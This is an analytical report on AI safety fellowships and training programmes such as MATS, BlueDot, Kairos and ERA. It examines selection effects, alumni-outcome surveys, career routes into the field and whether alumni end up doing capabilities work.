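Admitting only the top scorers can greatly weaken the correlation between interview scores and later involvement among those admitted. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among everyone interviewed, and both measures follow a bell curve. If the group admits the top 15 of 40, the correlation among those 15 falls to about 0.3. With 15 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the group would usually find no significant correlation even if the scores were useful.

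The organisers replied that in the spring cohorts they had admitted most of the 22 people they interviewed. That is a fair but partial answer, because taking the top 15 of 22 still reduces a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.37. The four cohorts together are more informative, with an average correlation of about −0.05, give or take very roughly 0.3. A true correlation of 0.5 among interviewees looks unlikely, because it should have produced an average of around 0.34. A true correlation of 0.3 should have produced about 0.2, which is consistent with Yale's data. The scores were probably not very good, but they may have been of some use.

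Following up the rejected applicants would not solve the problem on its own. If the fellowship itself makes people more involved, high scorers will be more involved partly because they got in. The organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had later become involved, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship. One reader suggested admitting people at random across the range of scores, which would test both the scores and the fellowship. In one autumn round the group admitted everyone it interviewed, which makes a fairer test of the scores possible.

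Another reader pointed out that if organisers accept only people who are already very keen, most of the cohort might have become involved anyway. Organisers could therefore use a score that predicts involvement perfectly and still select the people on whom the fellowship has the least effect.

The closest equivalent for research programmes is on the unsigned MATS site. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what MATS knew about applicants with the ratings that mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts of between 55 and 67 fellows, it attributes 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings to the applications. The accompanying text puts the share below 25 per cent in every cohort, which contradicts two of these figures. The analysis also used more information about each applicant in the two cohorts with the higher figures, and adding information to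 such a model can only raise the percentage, even if the information is worthless.

An unsigned overview on the same site recommends giving less weight to the coding test, or dropping it, because it predicts who gets in but not how mentors rate them. This reasoning is mistaken, because mentors rate only the applicants who got in, and selecting people on a score weakens its correlation with their later ratings. If MATS admitted only the top 6 per cent on some score, a correlation of 0.5 among applicants would shrink to about 0.2 among fellows. The effect was weaker for the coding test, which was only one part of the decision. But some applicants with poor coding scores may have got in only because they were exceptional at something else. With enough fellows like them, good coders would be rated no higher than the rest, even if coding helps. There may be other good reasons to drop the test,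 such as the time it takes.

### What a low acceptance rate means

Weak applications can lower a programme's acceptance rate without making it harder for strong applicants to get in, and at Kairos they have grown faster than strong ones. Suppose a programme always fills its 500 places from 1,000 strong applicants. If more weak applications raise the total from 2,400 to 6,000, the acceptance rate falls from 21 per cent to 8, but a strong applicant still has a one-in-two chance of getting in.

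The length of the application form also affects how many people apply. A short form brings in people who are only mildly interested, and MATS's record number of applicants, if the unsigned count is right, came in the year it shortened its form. A long form reduces the number of applications, which makes the programme look less selective. An organiser in Israel who commented on the Yale analysis warned that a long form may also put off promising newcomers, who are often busy and may not want to do a lot of work for something they aren't yet sure they care about. After reading the comments, another organiser decided to shorten her group's form.

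GovAI accepts about 0.5 per cent of applicants and MATS about 5 per cent. This tenfold gap doesn't measure the difference in ability between their fellows, or show that GovAI teaches its fellows more. The number of fellows per mentor is a better guide to how much help an applicant would get. At MATS it fell from 1.7 in summer 2025 to 1.2 in summer 2026, although some mentors share projects and may spend little time on each.

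A low acceptance rate also suggests a large selection effect. MATS looks for publications or other substantial work, an ability to learn quickly, and strong references from people respected in the field. An applicant with all of these has a fair chance of a research career without the programme.

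## From one programme to the next and into jobs

Ruth, the invented student, went from a discussion course to a part-time project, then to a summer fellowship and a job. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (2025), Christopher Clay studied what real people do by going through the LinkedIn profiles of participants in any of nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job.

### Clay's 647 profiles

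The nine fellowships were MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos (which places people in European AI policy), Tarbell (which trains journalists to cover AI), PIBBSS (which looks for experienced researchers), IAPS (a policy fellowship) and Apart's research fellowship. Clay recorded whether each person had done another AI safety fellowship, and when.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did an earlier fellowship | Did a later fellowship |
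|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

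Altogether 139 people had done another fellowship, which means 13 of them had done one before and another after. The remaining 508, or 79 per cent, listed only one. The true share who do several is probably higher. Clay thinks people are less likely to mention the less competitive fellowships on LinkedIn, and some of those he counted were still on their fellowship and hadn't had time to do another. He also missed everyone who doesn't mention a fellowship at all, and he estimates that he found at most about half of all alumni.

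The rows add up to 665 rather than 647, presumably because some people appear under two fellowships. Other people must be missing from some rows, because Clay found nine people who had moved between GovAI and IAPS but lists only four IAPS fellows with any other fellowship. The figures for the smallest programmes are therefore unreliable.

ERA and MATS are large enough to compare. At ERA, 20 per cent of fellows did another fellowship later and 10 per cent had done one earlier, while at MATS the figures were 7 and 15 per cent. The difference in later fellowships is too big to put down to chance, but the difference in earlier ones could easily be chance. Clay infers that ERA comes earlier in people's careers, which surprised him because he considers it about as prestigious and competitive as most of the other fellowships. Someone who had applied to these programmes had the same impression, and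 thought that MATS and GovAI expected more knowledge of the field than ERA, Pivotal or Talos.

Clay also classified alumni by their current jobs. He put about 80 per cent in AI safety, mostly at non-profits, but warned that these results were only a rough guide. He had worked quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide which jobs counted. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, cautions that the true figure is probably lower, especially for short or remote programmes. The figure may also be too high because people who have left the field have less reason to keep a fellowship on their profile.

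### Is there a ladder?

People in the field often talk as if there were a standard route. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026) describe a "well-worn trajectory" for researchers from a BlueDot course to ARENA (a four-to-five-week bootcamp for engineers), then SPAR, MATS and finally a junior research job.

In Clay's data, 13 people, or 6 per cent of the MATS profiles, had done both SPAR and MATS. That is the largest overlap between MATS and any other programme, ahead of AI Safety Camp with nine people and ARENA with seven. Even if three-quarters of the people who had done SPAR left it off their profiles, only about a quarter of MATS fellows would have done both. Clay counted moves in either direction, so some of the 13 may have done MATS first.

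Policy fellows move between programmes more often. Thirteen people had moved between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. These numbers are the same as for the three MATS links, although GovAI has only about half as many profiles as MATS.

Catherine Brewer took a route of this kind, from Oxford's effective altruism group to the Cambridge fellowship that became ERA, then to GovAI and a job at Open Philanthropy. Max Nadeau ended up at the same foundation without doing any of Clay's nine fellowships. Someone he met at a retreat offered him work as a teaching assistant on a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, and gave him three weeks to learn the material. The work led to an internship. Marius Hobbhahn went to MATS in 2023 while doing a doctorate in machine learning, and afterwards founded Apollo Research, which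 tests AI models for deception. All three stories come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving. She picked people whose work she admires, so the stories show that several routes can succeed but not how often each one does.

Some steps are common, but there is no fixed sequence. A student rejected by SPAR can still get into MATS. Clay thought it inefficient that over a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship at a similar level. A reader disagreed, arguing that a fellowship provides funding and a mentor during a career change, and that some people need six months of that support instead of three.

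### Too few people to supervise the newcomers

Topaz and colleagues expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and they estimated that the field had a few thousand researchers. Their total includes part-time programmes such as SPAR and may double-count people who do two programmes in a year. Even so, the field would have to grow extremely fast to employ most of these fellows.

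At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field needed. Their organisations had plenty of talented junior candidates but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors properly, so even organisations with money to spend looked for people who needed hardly any supervision. Some of the larger employers could have supervised more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

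Because supervision is so scarce, employers want to avoid hiring mistakes, and they rely on people who have worked with the candidate. A reference from a researcher they trust counts for more than a degree, an interview or even a publication. Academic references count for little because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship lets a known researcher watch a student work for three months. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned page on the MATS site, describes a 2025 survey of alumni in which 32 people said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that it had got them a mentor's reference.

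A fellowship can change someone's career without increasing the number of researchers in the field. Suppose an employer can supervise only two new people, and a reference from her fellowship gets Ruth one of the places. Someone else then misses out, so the field gains only if Ruth is better than that person or needs less supervision.

Employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Some also wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many candidates. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors tend to accept bad code that someone then has to rewrite.

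These are one interviewer's impressions, and MATS benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. The finding that senior people are in short supply is probably not self-serving, since MATS mostly trains juniors. The employers' predictions are harder to trust. MATS had done 31 similar interviews in 2024, but when a reader asked how accurate the earlier forecasts had been, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

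MATS has since begun to offer longer posts for more independent researchers. Its residency lasts six to 24 months, pays a salary of at least $155,000 and takes up to 30 people a year, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

Some alumni also create jobs. When critics said in 2023 that programmes were producing more researchers than the field could employ, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that three alumni had already started teams or organisations that were hiring others. He also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more relevant work or gained skills for a later safety job. This standard is generous because almost any technical job teaches skills that might be useful later.

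### The shortage of generalists

By April 2026, Topaz and colleagues thought that generalists, who run projects and organisations, had overtaken researchers as the hardest people to find. They reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements.

They based this on their own hiring, conversations with about 30 senior people, and anecdotes from unnamed organisations. They were also announcing a new programme for generalists, the Generator Residency, run by Kairos and the Berkeley research centre Constellation.

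Their training figures are weaker evidence of a shortage than they first appear. They counted about 300 places a year for people who aren't researchers, roughly one for every seven or eight research places. But they also say the field employs a few hundred such people and a few thousand researchers, or roughly one to ten. On these numbers, programmes train slightly more generalists per researcher than the field employs. The better argument for a shortage is that few of the 300 become generalists. The count includes student organisers on Pathfinder, most of whom want to be researchers, and they estimate that the existing routes into field-building lead to only five to ten hires a year.

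Hundreds of applicants are not good enough, Topaz and colleagues say, because a programme manager needs to understand AI safety and care about it, whereas an organisation can hire an accountant or a lawyer from anywhere. One person who runs educational programmes agreed in a comment, saying that hiring from outside had gone badly and that many of the best staff were volunteers who had proved that they got things done.

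Others think employers are looking in the wrong places. Participants in *AI safety is maturing*, an investigation of the same shortage, suggested that a competent senior professional can learn enough about the field in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. A reader who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to hear that such people were scarce, because the bootcamp had many of them trying to get in. Another reader, commenting on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, pointed out that the environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people who know how to build a movement. If the necessary knowledge takes weeks to learn, employers could end much of the shortage by hiring these people and teaching them, but if it takes a year, the field needs more programmes like the Generator Residency. None of these accounts compares insiders and outsiders in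 the same job.

The field's leaders also see more need for advocacy and policy work than for technical research. Before a private meeting on existential risk in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Of the 58 who answered, 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 areas. One respondent wrote that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies, and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could lead organisations.

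A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook and had given them memos by its leading figures to read. An organiser replied that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The survey also asked about areas of work, not types of job. An advocacy group, for example, needs people who know how to lobby, and a generalist with a background in student clubs may not know how.

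The shortage of grantmakers, the people who decide which projects a foundation supports, is easier to measure in money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 of them worldwide. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's recruiters say a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if they hire one fewer, that money usually goes unspent. Although this is a job advertisement, the recruiters are also admitting that their employer can't spend all the money it has.

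Organisations have already begun to respond to the shortage. Kairos reports that MATS has launched a track for founders and field-builders and that many more people are moving from research into generalist work. A student who trains for today's shortage may therefore find it smaller when she finishes.

### Applicants who don't get in

Employers have published a good deal about hiring, but rejected applicants have published very little. Kidd is an exception, and we know about his rejections because of his later career. Two research institutes rejected him before he joined the trial round of MATS, according to Bergal. He then sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and ended up running it.

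Two readers of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* described barriers to getting fellowships and jobs. One complained that most are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to the rest of the world are for technical people. The other wrote, "I have tried applying. No one will hire me," and blamed a preference for people from Western institutions. Two comments can't show how common either experience is, or whether employers were wrong to reject the second reader.

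However, there is evidence that programmes turn away capable people. When MATS still accepted about 15 per cent of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. MATS now accepts about 5 per cent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that overloaded reviewers reject some promising applicants more or less at random, and proposes that someone who narrowly misses a place at one programme should go straight to an interview at another.

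Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database that would make this easier. It could help an applicant ranked 121st for 120 places at MATS. It might also make programmes' decisions more alike, because one programme could see a lukewarm note from a reviewer at another. Applicants would then gain less from applying to several programmes. Kairos says that people will be able to see everything on their profiles and opt out at any time.

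### How soon fellows become useful

Kairos now thinks its strongest participants start to have an impact within five to nine months, not one to three years. Bergal has also seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

Both may be right about the people they have in mind, but looking at recent participants can make the move into jobs seem faster than it is. Suppose two students join a programme in January, and one finds a job in July and the other two years later. Anyone who checks in September will see only the one who took six months. Kairos began only in mid-2024, so when it revised its estimate, none of its participants could have taken three years to find a job. It may have allowed for this, but its announcement doesn't explain how.

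Kairos also bases the estimate partly on how quickly people change direction, which differs from how quickly they become useful. Marketplace reported in October 2026 that Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a job at Amazon worth nearly $200,000 a year for a Pivotal fellowship at a third of the pay. He had changed direction quickly but still had to do the fellowship.

The estimate is fairly consistent with the employers' complaints, because employers want people who need little supervision and the estimate covers only Kairos's best people. For an ordinary beginner, the University of Chicago organiser's guess that getting a job takes three years or more may be more accurate.

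One reader of Bergal's article guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never match AI systems in research ability. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, and that newcomers can use the models too. The first reader conceded that their own argument applies much less to policy and communications. If so, a student's prospects depend a good deal on which kind of work she chooses.

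### Do fellowships staff the frontier AI companies?

A programme that teaches people how advanced AI works may train future staff for the companies that build it. The main worry is that they will do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful.

In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent of his sample, about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. That may include people in policy, security or administration, so the share in capabilities work could be smaller. If his rough estimate that 80 per cent worked in AI safety is also right, there were about 18 alumni in AI safety for each one in these jobs.

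The usual reply is that safety is the much smaller field and so gains more from each new person. One of Bergal's readers illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each field, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500. The ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the graduates went into capabilities research.

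Whether that reduces risk depends on what the two groups are doing. Suppose dangerous AI takes 105,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, and making it safe takes 12,000 researcher-years of safety work. Without the programme, the AI arrives in 10.5 years and the safety work takes 12, which is too late. With it, the AI arrives in 10 years and the safety work takes 8. The programme brings dangerous AI forward by six months but still prevents a disaster. If both kinds of work speed up in proportion to the number of people doing them, only the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers matters.

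Some safety work doesn't speed up like that. If the world needs a treaty that takes 10.2 years to negotiate however many people work on it, then without the programme the treaty will be ready about four months before the AI, and with the programme it will be ready about two months after. The result is worse even though the ratio has improved in the same way.

The ratio can also be misleading if the people who go into capabilities are unusually good. If each of the 500 did as much as ten ordinary capabilities researchers, and the 500 in safety were average, the effective ratio would be 15,000 to 1,500, or 10:1 again, and the AI would arrive in seven years. This matters for programmes that accept one applicant in twenty, because frontier AI companies can outbid non-profits for their best participants.

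It is also hard to decide which work counts as "safety". Another reader argued that making current models behave well enough to use may speed up their development and deployment without solving the harder problem of controlling systems much more capable than people. Someone doing that work therefore counts partly on both sides of the ratio.

Kidd estimated in 2023 that adding one typical MATS fellow to safety would offset adding five to ten typical researchers to capabilities. He thought that most capabilities researchers did pointless work such as image generation, and that safety still had easier problems to solve. At five to one, a programme would do net harm only if more than 83 per cent of its graduates went into capabilities, and at ten to one, only if more than 91 per cent did. In a later comment, MATS put the break-even point nearer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety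 researcher, and said that its employed alumni actually included eight in safety for each one in capabilities. But these estimates compare typical researchers, whereas critics worry most about alumni good enough to join a frontier company's main research team.

Kidd also argued that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The typical fellow had a postgraduate background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth were undergraduates. This is a good defence of MATS but a weaker one of student clubs, because a first-year student who attends casually has not yet chosen a career and might never have gone into AI.

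One of Bergal's readers pointed to a much larger example, saying that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. If they count, the reader argued, field-building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that the whole movement concerned with these risks would then have to count too, and that without it the world would be facing them with less understanding. She added that so much money now goes into AI that today's programmes can hardly speed it up. Her second point is the stronger one for deciding what to fund now, since nobody can know how the past fifteen years would have gone without the movement. Habryka, who also took part in the debate, judged programmes by the incentives their graduates would face. He was suspicious of those that mostly lead people to places that reward building more powerful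 AI. By that test, a safety job at a frontier company could also be a bad result.

### Training outside academia

If employers discount professors' references, a student who wants to work in AI safety has a reason to spend her summer with people already in the field instead of in a university laboratory. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that young researchers can get their training, funding and readers without leaving the field, and that many publish first on the forum LessWrong. A small group of donors supports much of this, and around San Francisco colleagues and funders are often also friends, housemates or partners. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet".

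People who learned from one another may mistake agreement for evidence. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability pay little attention to academic work and reinvent existing methods. Another group compared studies of scheming by AI systems with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, so it belongs to the circle it criticises.

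Defenders answer that universities are too slow and too poor for this work. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Many reviewers are overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Few professors can afford to train a leading model, and companies keep the best ones closed. Academics also had years to take up the subject, but until recently most dismissed it as a fringe concern.

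This is a good reason to post results before review, but a weak reason to avoid review afterwards. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, heard three explanations for avoiding it from safety researchers outside universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy. The first is what the critics are complaining about. As for the second, a mentor could teach them to write a paper in a summer.

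MATS fellows are less isolated than this suggests. In the alumni survey on the unsigned site, about a third of 106 respondents reported having a paper at a leading conference, although people with something to report were probably more likely to reply. MATS also tries to stop fellows from simply adopting their mentors' opinions. Kidd wrote that each fellow had to write a research plan explaining which danger the project addressed and how it would help, and that MATS housed fellows from different research groups together so that they would argue.

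## What follow-up of alumni shows

Most of what we know about alumni comes from follow-up that the programmes carry out themselves. For example, in early 2022 the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran an online course on AI alignment using Richard Ngo's syllabus, which nine student groups were also teaching that spring. Two years later the course's organisers, by then at BlueDot Impact, tried to find out what everyone they had offered a place had gone on to do.

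### The 2022 alignment course

The organisers made offers to 342 of the 450 applicants, about three-quarters. They judged that 18 of the 342 already worked in AI safety, based on an application form that asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in the field and career plans. To count how many did so later, BlueDot Impact searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent a survey in January 2024. It found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, which is 36 per cent of the 342, though BlueDot gives the figure as 37 per cent.

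BlueDot searched online for all the alumni, so its figure didn't depend on who chose to answer a survey. The figure may be too low, because someone who left few traces online and ignored the survey would count as working outside the field. But the standard was also loose, which could push the figure up. BlueDot had to judge people's reasons for doing their jobs as well as the jobs themselves, and an engineer who blogs about alignment in the evenings may look more committed online than at work.

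BlueDot's figure is a share of the 342 people it offered places, not all of whom took the course, because in 2022 it didn't know who attended each session or did the reading. If 250 of them attended regularly, including 110 of the 123 who were working in AI safety, the share among regular participants would be 44 per cent. The other 13 would be counted as successes even though they missed most of the course. BlueDot now records attendance and breaks up groups that too few people attend, so it could calculate the share of regular participants for its current courses.

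BlueDot gets 105 newcomers by subtracting the 18 people who were already in the field from the 123 who were in it two years later, which is right only if all 18 stayed. If four had left, there would be 109 newcomers. BlueDot also judged the 18 from application forms and the 123 largely from what it found online, so a blog post about alignment might have counted towards the 123 but not the 18. These problems probably don't change the number much. Many people who were interested in AI safety in early 2022 were working on it by early 2024, though BlueDot credits the course with bringing in only 20 of them.

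### MATS's first four cohorts

In early to mid 2024, MATS instead surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72 people (46 per cent) responded. Of these, 49 per cent (35 people) had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29 per cent (21 people) were doing alignment research independently. MATS's headline figure of 78 per cent combines these two groups.

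Independent researchers can have a year's salary from a foundation or be living on a few months of savings. One of the alumni called independent research gruelling and lonely. Another had spent years applying for AI safety posts that suited their circumstances, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would contribute much. The 49 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to how many respondents had found a place in an organisation, although it includes interns.

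The other 54 per cent of alumni didn't reply. If 72 people are 46 per cent of the total, there were about 157 alumni, of whom 85 are missing. The 56 respondents in alignment work give a range for the whole group:

- if none of the 85 worked in alignment: 56 ÷ 157 = 36 per cent
- if all of them did: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90 per cent

Counting only jobs and internships, the range is 22 to 76 per cent, though neither end is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in alignment work, the figure for all alumni would be about 57 per cent. People with good news tend to reply more often, so the true figure was probably below 78 per cent, but it is impossible to tell from the replies how far below.

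MATS corrected its figure for capabilities work from 7 per cent (five people) to 1.4 per cent (one person). Two of the original five had not finished the programme in the period that the survey covered, and another two had replied only in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data for its statistics. Including the two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1 per cent, but MATS fairly objected that this would ignore other late respondents who did not work on capabilities.

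One of the three said they were on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model. Another said they did both alignment and pretraining there. The third said they worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, at an incubator called Entrepreneur First, which does not sound like capabilities work. People on the safety teams of frontier AI companies usually put themselves in the alignment category.

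With numbers this small, one person's answer changes the result. The larger worry is who didn't reply. Among respondents with jobs, the survey found a ratio of 35 to 1 between alignment and capabilities work, whereas MATS later said its career data showed a ratio of 8 to 1 between safety and capabilities. Some alumni may have changed jobs in between, or MATS may have drawn the categories differently. But alumni who had gone to build more powerful models had less reason to fill in a form from a safety programme, and if many of them didn't reply, the survey made MATS look better than it was.

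Some 68 per cent of survey respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong. When MATS asked whether the publication would have happened without the programme, 78 per cent said that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. This figure combines two very different answers, and a cautious person could say "possibly" about almost any publication. Only 10 per cent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Some 54 per cent of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64 per cent of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

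A few respondents thought the programme had done them some harm. One thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job. Another felt out of place among AI safety people and lost interest for a while. These answers show that unhappy alumni do sometimes reply.

### Five months after an extension

A smaller follow-up, *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, gives more detail about the work that people found. After MATS's ten-week main programme in early 2024, 50 fellows applied to continue their research for another four months, and 36 got a place. They needed an endorsement from their mentor, a good research plan and a grant, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. The retrospective describes what they were doing by December 2024, about five months after the extension ended.

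Eighteen of the 36 replied. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. The share of all 36 working full-time in the field is therefore between 31 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were, and 81 per cent, if all of them were.

Few of the 18 were employees of a safety organisation. Six were doing independent research, four were doing doctorates, and one had co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organisation. MATS counts one person at a technical safety organisation. It also mentions about three at "established" organisations, but these probably include someone who had joined a frontier AI company in a non-safety job. Most of the fellows had wanted to work at a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

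MATS said that its help for departing fellows had partly failed the three people without work. It thought some of them had lacked a backup plan, and acknowledged that there were fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them. Most fellows who answered an earlier survey were already worried about this before they left, and many had noticed that leading companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

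MATS had chosen these people twice, for the programme and again for the extension, so they were probably stronger than the average fellow. Five months is also a short time to find a job. Some of them will have found one since, and any of the three out of work at that point who did so would count as successes in later totals.

### The 80 per cent figure

Since 2025 MATS has mostly advertised one figure, that 80 per cent of its alumni work on AI safety or security. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, its call for applications that autumn, gave this figure for alumni who had graduated before 2025 and added that 10 per cent of them had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* repeats both figures as approximate but drops the cut-off date, so they seem to cover all 446 fellows to date. By mid-2026, when the total had passed 527, the MATS home page still gave 80 per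 cent. Elsewhere MATS gives 75 per cent for alumni from before 2026.

Where MATS reports these numbers, it doesn't explain how it arrived at them or how it counts alumni it can't trace. After the 2024 survey, it said it was looking up where every alumnus worked, mostly using public information. If the 80 per cent comes from that search, it is stronger evidence than a survey with a 46 per cent response rate, but MATS would still need to publish its method.

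The missing cut-off date could matter a lot, because 75 of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 programme were going on to the six-month extension. These 75 were doing AI safety research, but with MATS's support. If MATS counted them among the alumni who "now work directly" in the field, they made up about a sixth of the 446. The autumn 2025 version avoids the problem by leaving out everyone who graduated that year.

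MATS has also widened the category of work it counts. In 2024 it counted work on alignment and control, in 2025 it counted AI safety and security, and by 2026 its home page referred to alignment, transparency and security. Someone who protects a data centre against theft of a model might not have counted in 2024 but would now. The change makes sense because MATS now has a security track, but the figures of 78 per cent in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025 don't show that the rate held steady. For 80 per cent of the 157 early alumni to have been in the field by the time of the survey, about 70 of the 85 who didn't respond would have had to work in it, a slightly higher share than among those who did.

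A further MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, doesn't settle the matter. An unsigned analysis covers 106 of the 123 people who answered, out of roughly 450 fellows so far. Its table adds up to 101 of the 106 at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying text puts the share at 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also has 86 of the 106 at frontier AI companies, including all 18 people in the most recent extension group, which is very hard to believe. Nearly a third of the 106 came from that group or from the summer 2025 cohort before it, so they had barely left, if they had left at all. The analyst treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer, but the errors make them of little use even as an upper bound.

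### Kairos, ML4Good and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Kairos used a stricter standard, counting only people with full-time roles at organisations that it considered part of the core of AI safety or policy and committed to the same aims. It found roughly 80 in 2026, a count it calls conservative. Its definition excludes independent researchers and presumably doctoral students, two groups that together made up more than half of the respondents in MATS's extension survey.

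It has not published the number of participants it searched for, so the 80 can't be turned into a rate. SPAR alone expects to take well over 500 people in its latest round. If Kairos's programmes had had 1,000 participants in total, the rate would be 8 per cent, and with 2,000 it would be 4 per cent. Many participants joined recently and are still students, so a low rate now would not mean much.

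Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* records a grant of $140,382 for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps. In mid-2026 ML4Good's founder wrote that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni (about 38 per cent) worked in the field, but told readers to discount the claim. The founder gave no method, and the examples include people at MATS, the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. Any who were MATS fellows may later be counted in MATS's figures too, the same double counting that affects Georgia Tech's placements.

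The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), reports in its *Summer Research Fellowship* notice that most of the researchers it hired over the previous four years had been its summer fellows. This shows that the fellowship is a good way to be noticed there, but not how likely a fellow is to get a job. For example, if seven of the centre's ten hires were former fellows, but it had trained 60 fellows over the same period, only about 12 per cent of its fellows would have been hired.

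### The summer fellowships on existential risk

The summer fellowships that began at Stanford, Cambridge, Geneva and Chicago have published much less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* contains twelve testimonials and lists the employers of 27 former fellows, out of more than 200. It includes no placement rate. The 27 are about an eighth of all fellows, but ERA presents them as a selection, so the share working in the field could be much higher.

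The alumni list includes Gabriel Mukobi and Alexander Davies, who started the AI safety groups at Stanford and Harvard, and places them at the American and British government institutes for AI safety, respectively. It also includes Catherine Brewer, who went to Coefficient Giving after the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A student group or another fellowship could also claim credit for any of their careers. The list can also go out of date. It places Claire Dennis at GovAI, while a longer profile above it lists her as working on AI governance at Microsoft.

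ERA chose these alumni because they work on risks from frontier AI. That makes sense for a programme that now concentrates on AI, but it leaves out people who came in earlier years to study something else. In 2023 ERA published profiles of six past fellows and warned that they were not a representative sample. One had researched nuclear risk and was working as a data scientist for the European Commission, on early warning of conflicts outside the EU. Another hoped to work on catastrophic climate risk. A third had studied protests against AI and wasn't sure of staying in the area. The first two could have the careers that the original fellowship was meant to encourage and still not appear on the current list.

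ERA said in 2023 that it was evaluating its impact and might publish the results. No such evaluation seems to be public.

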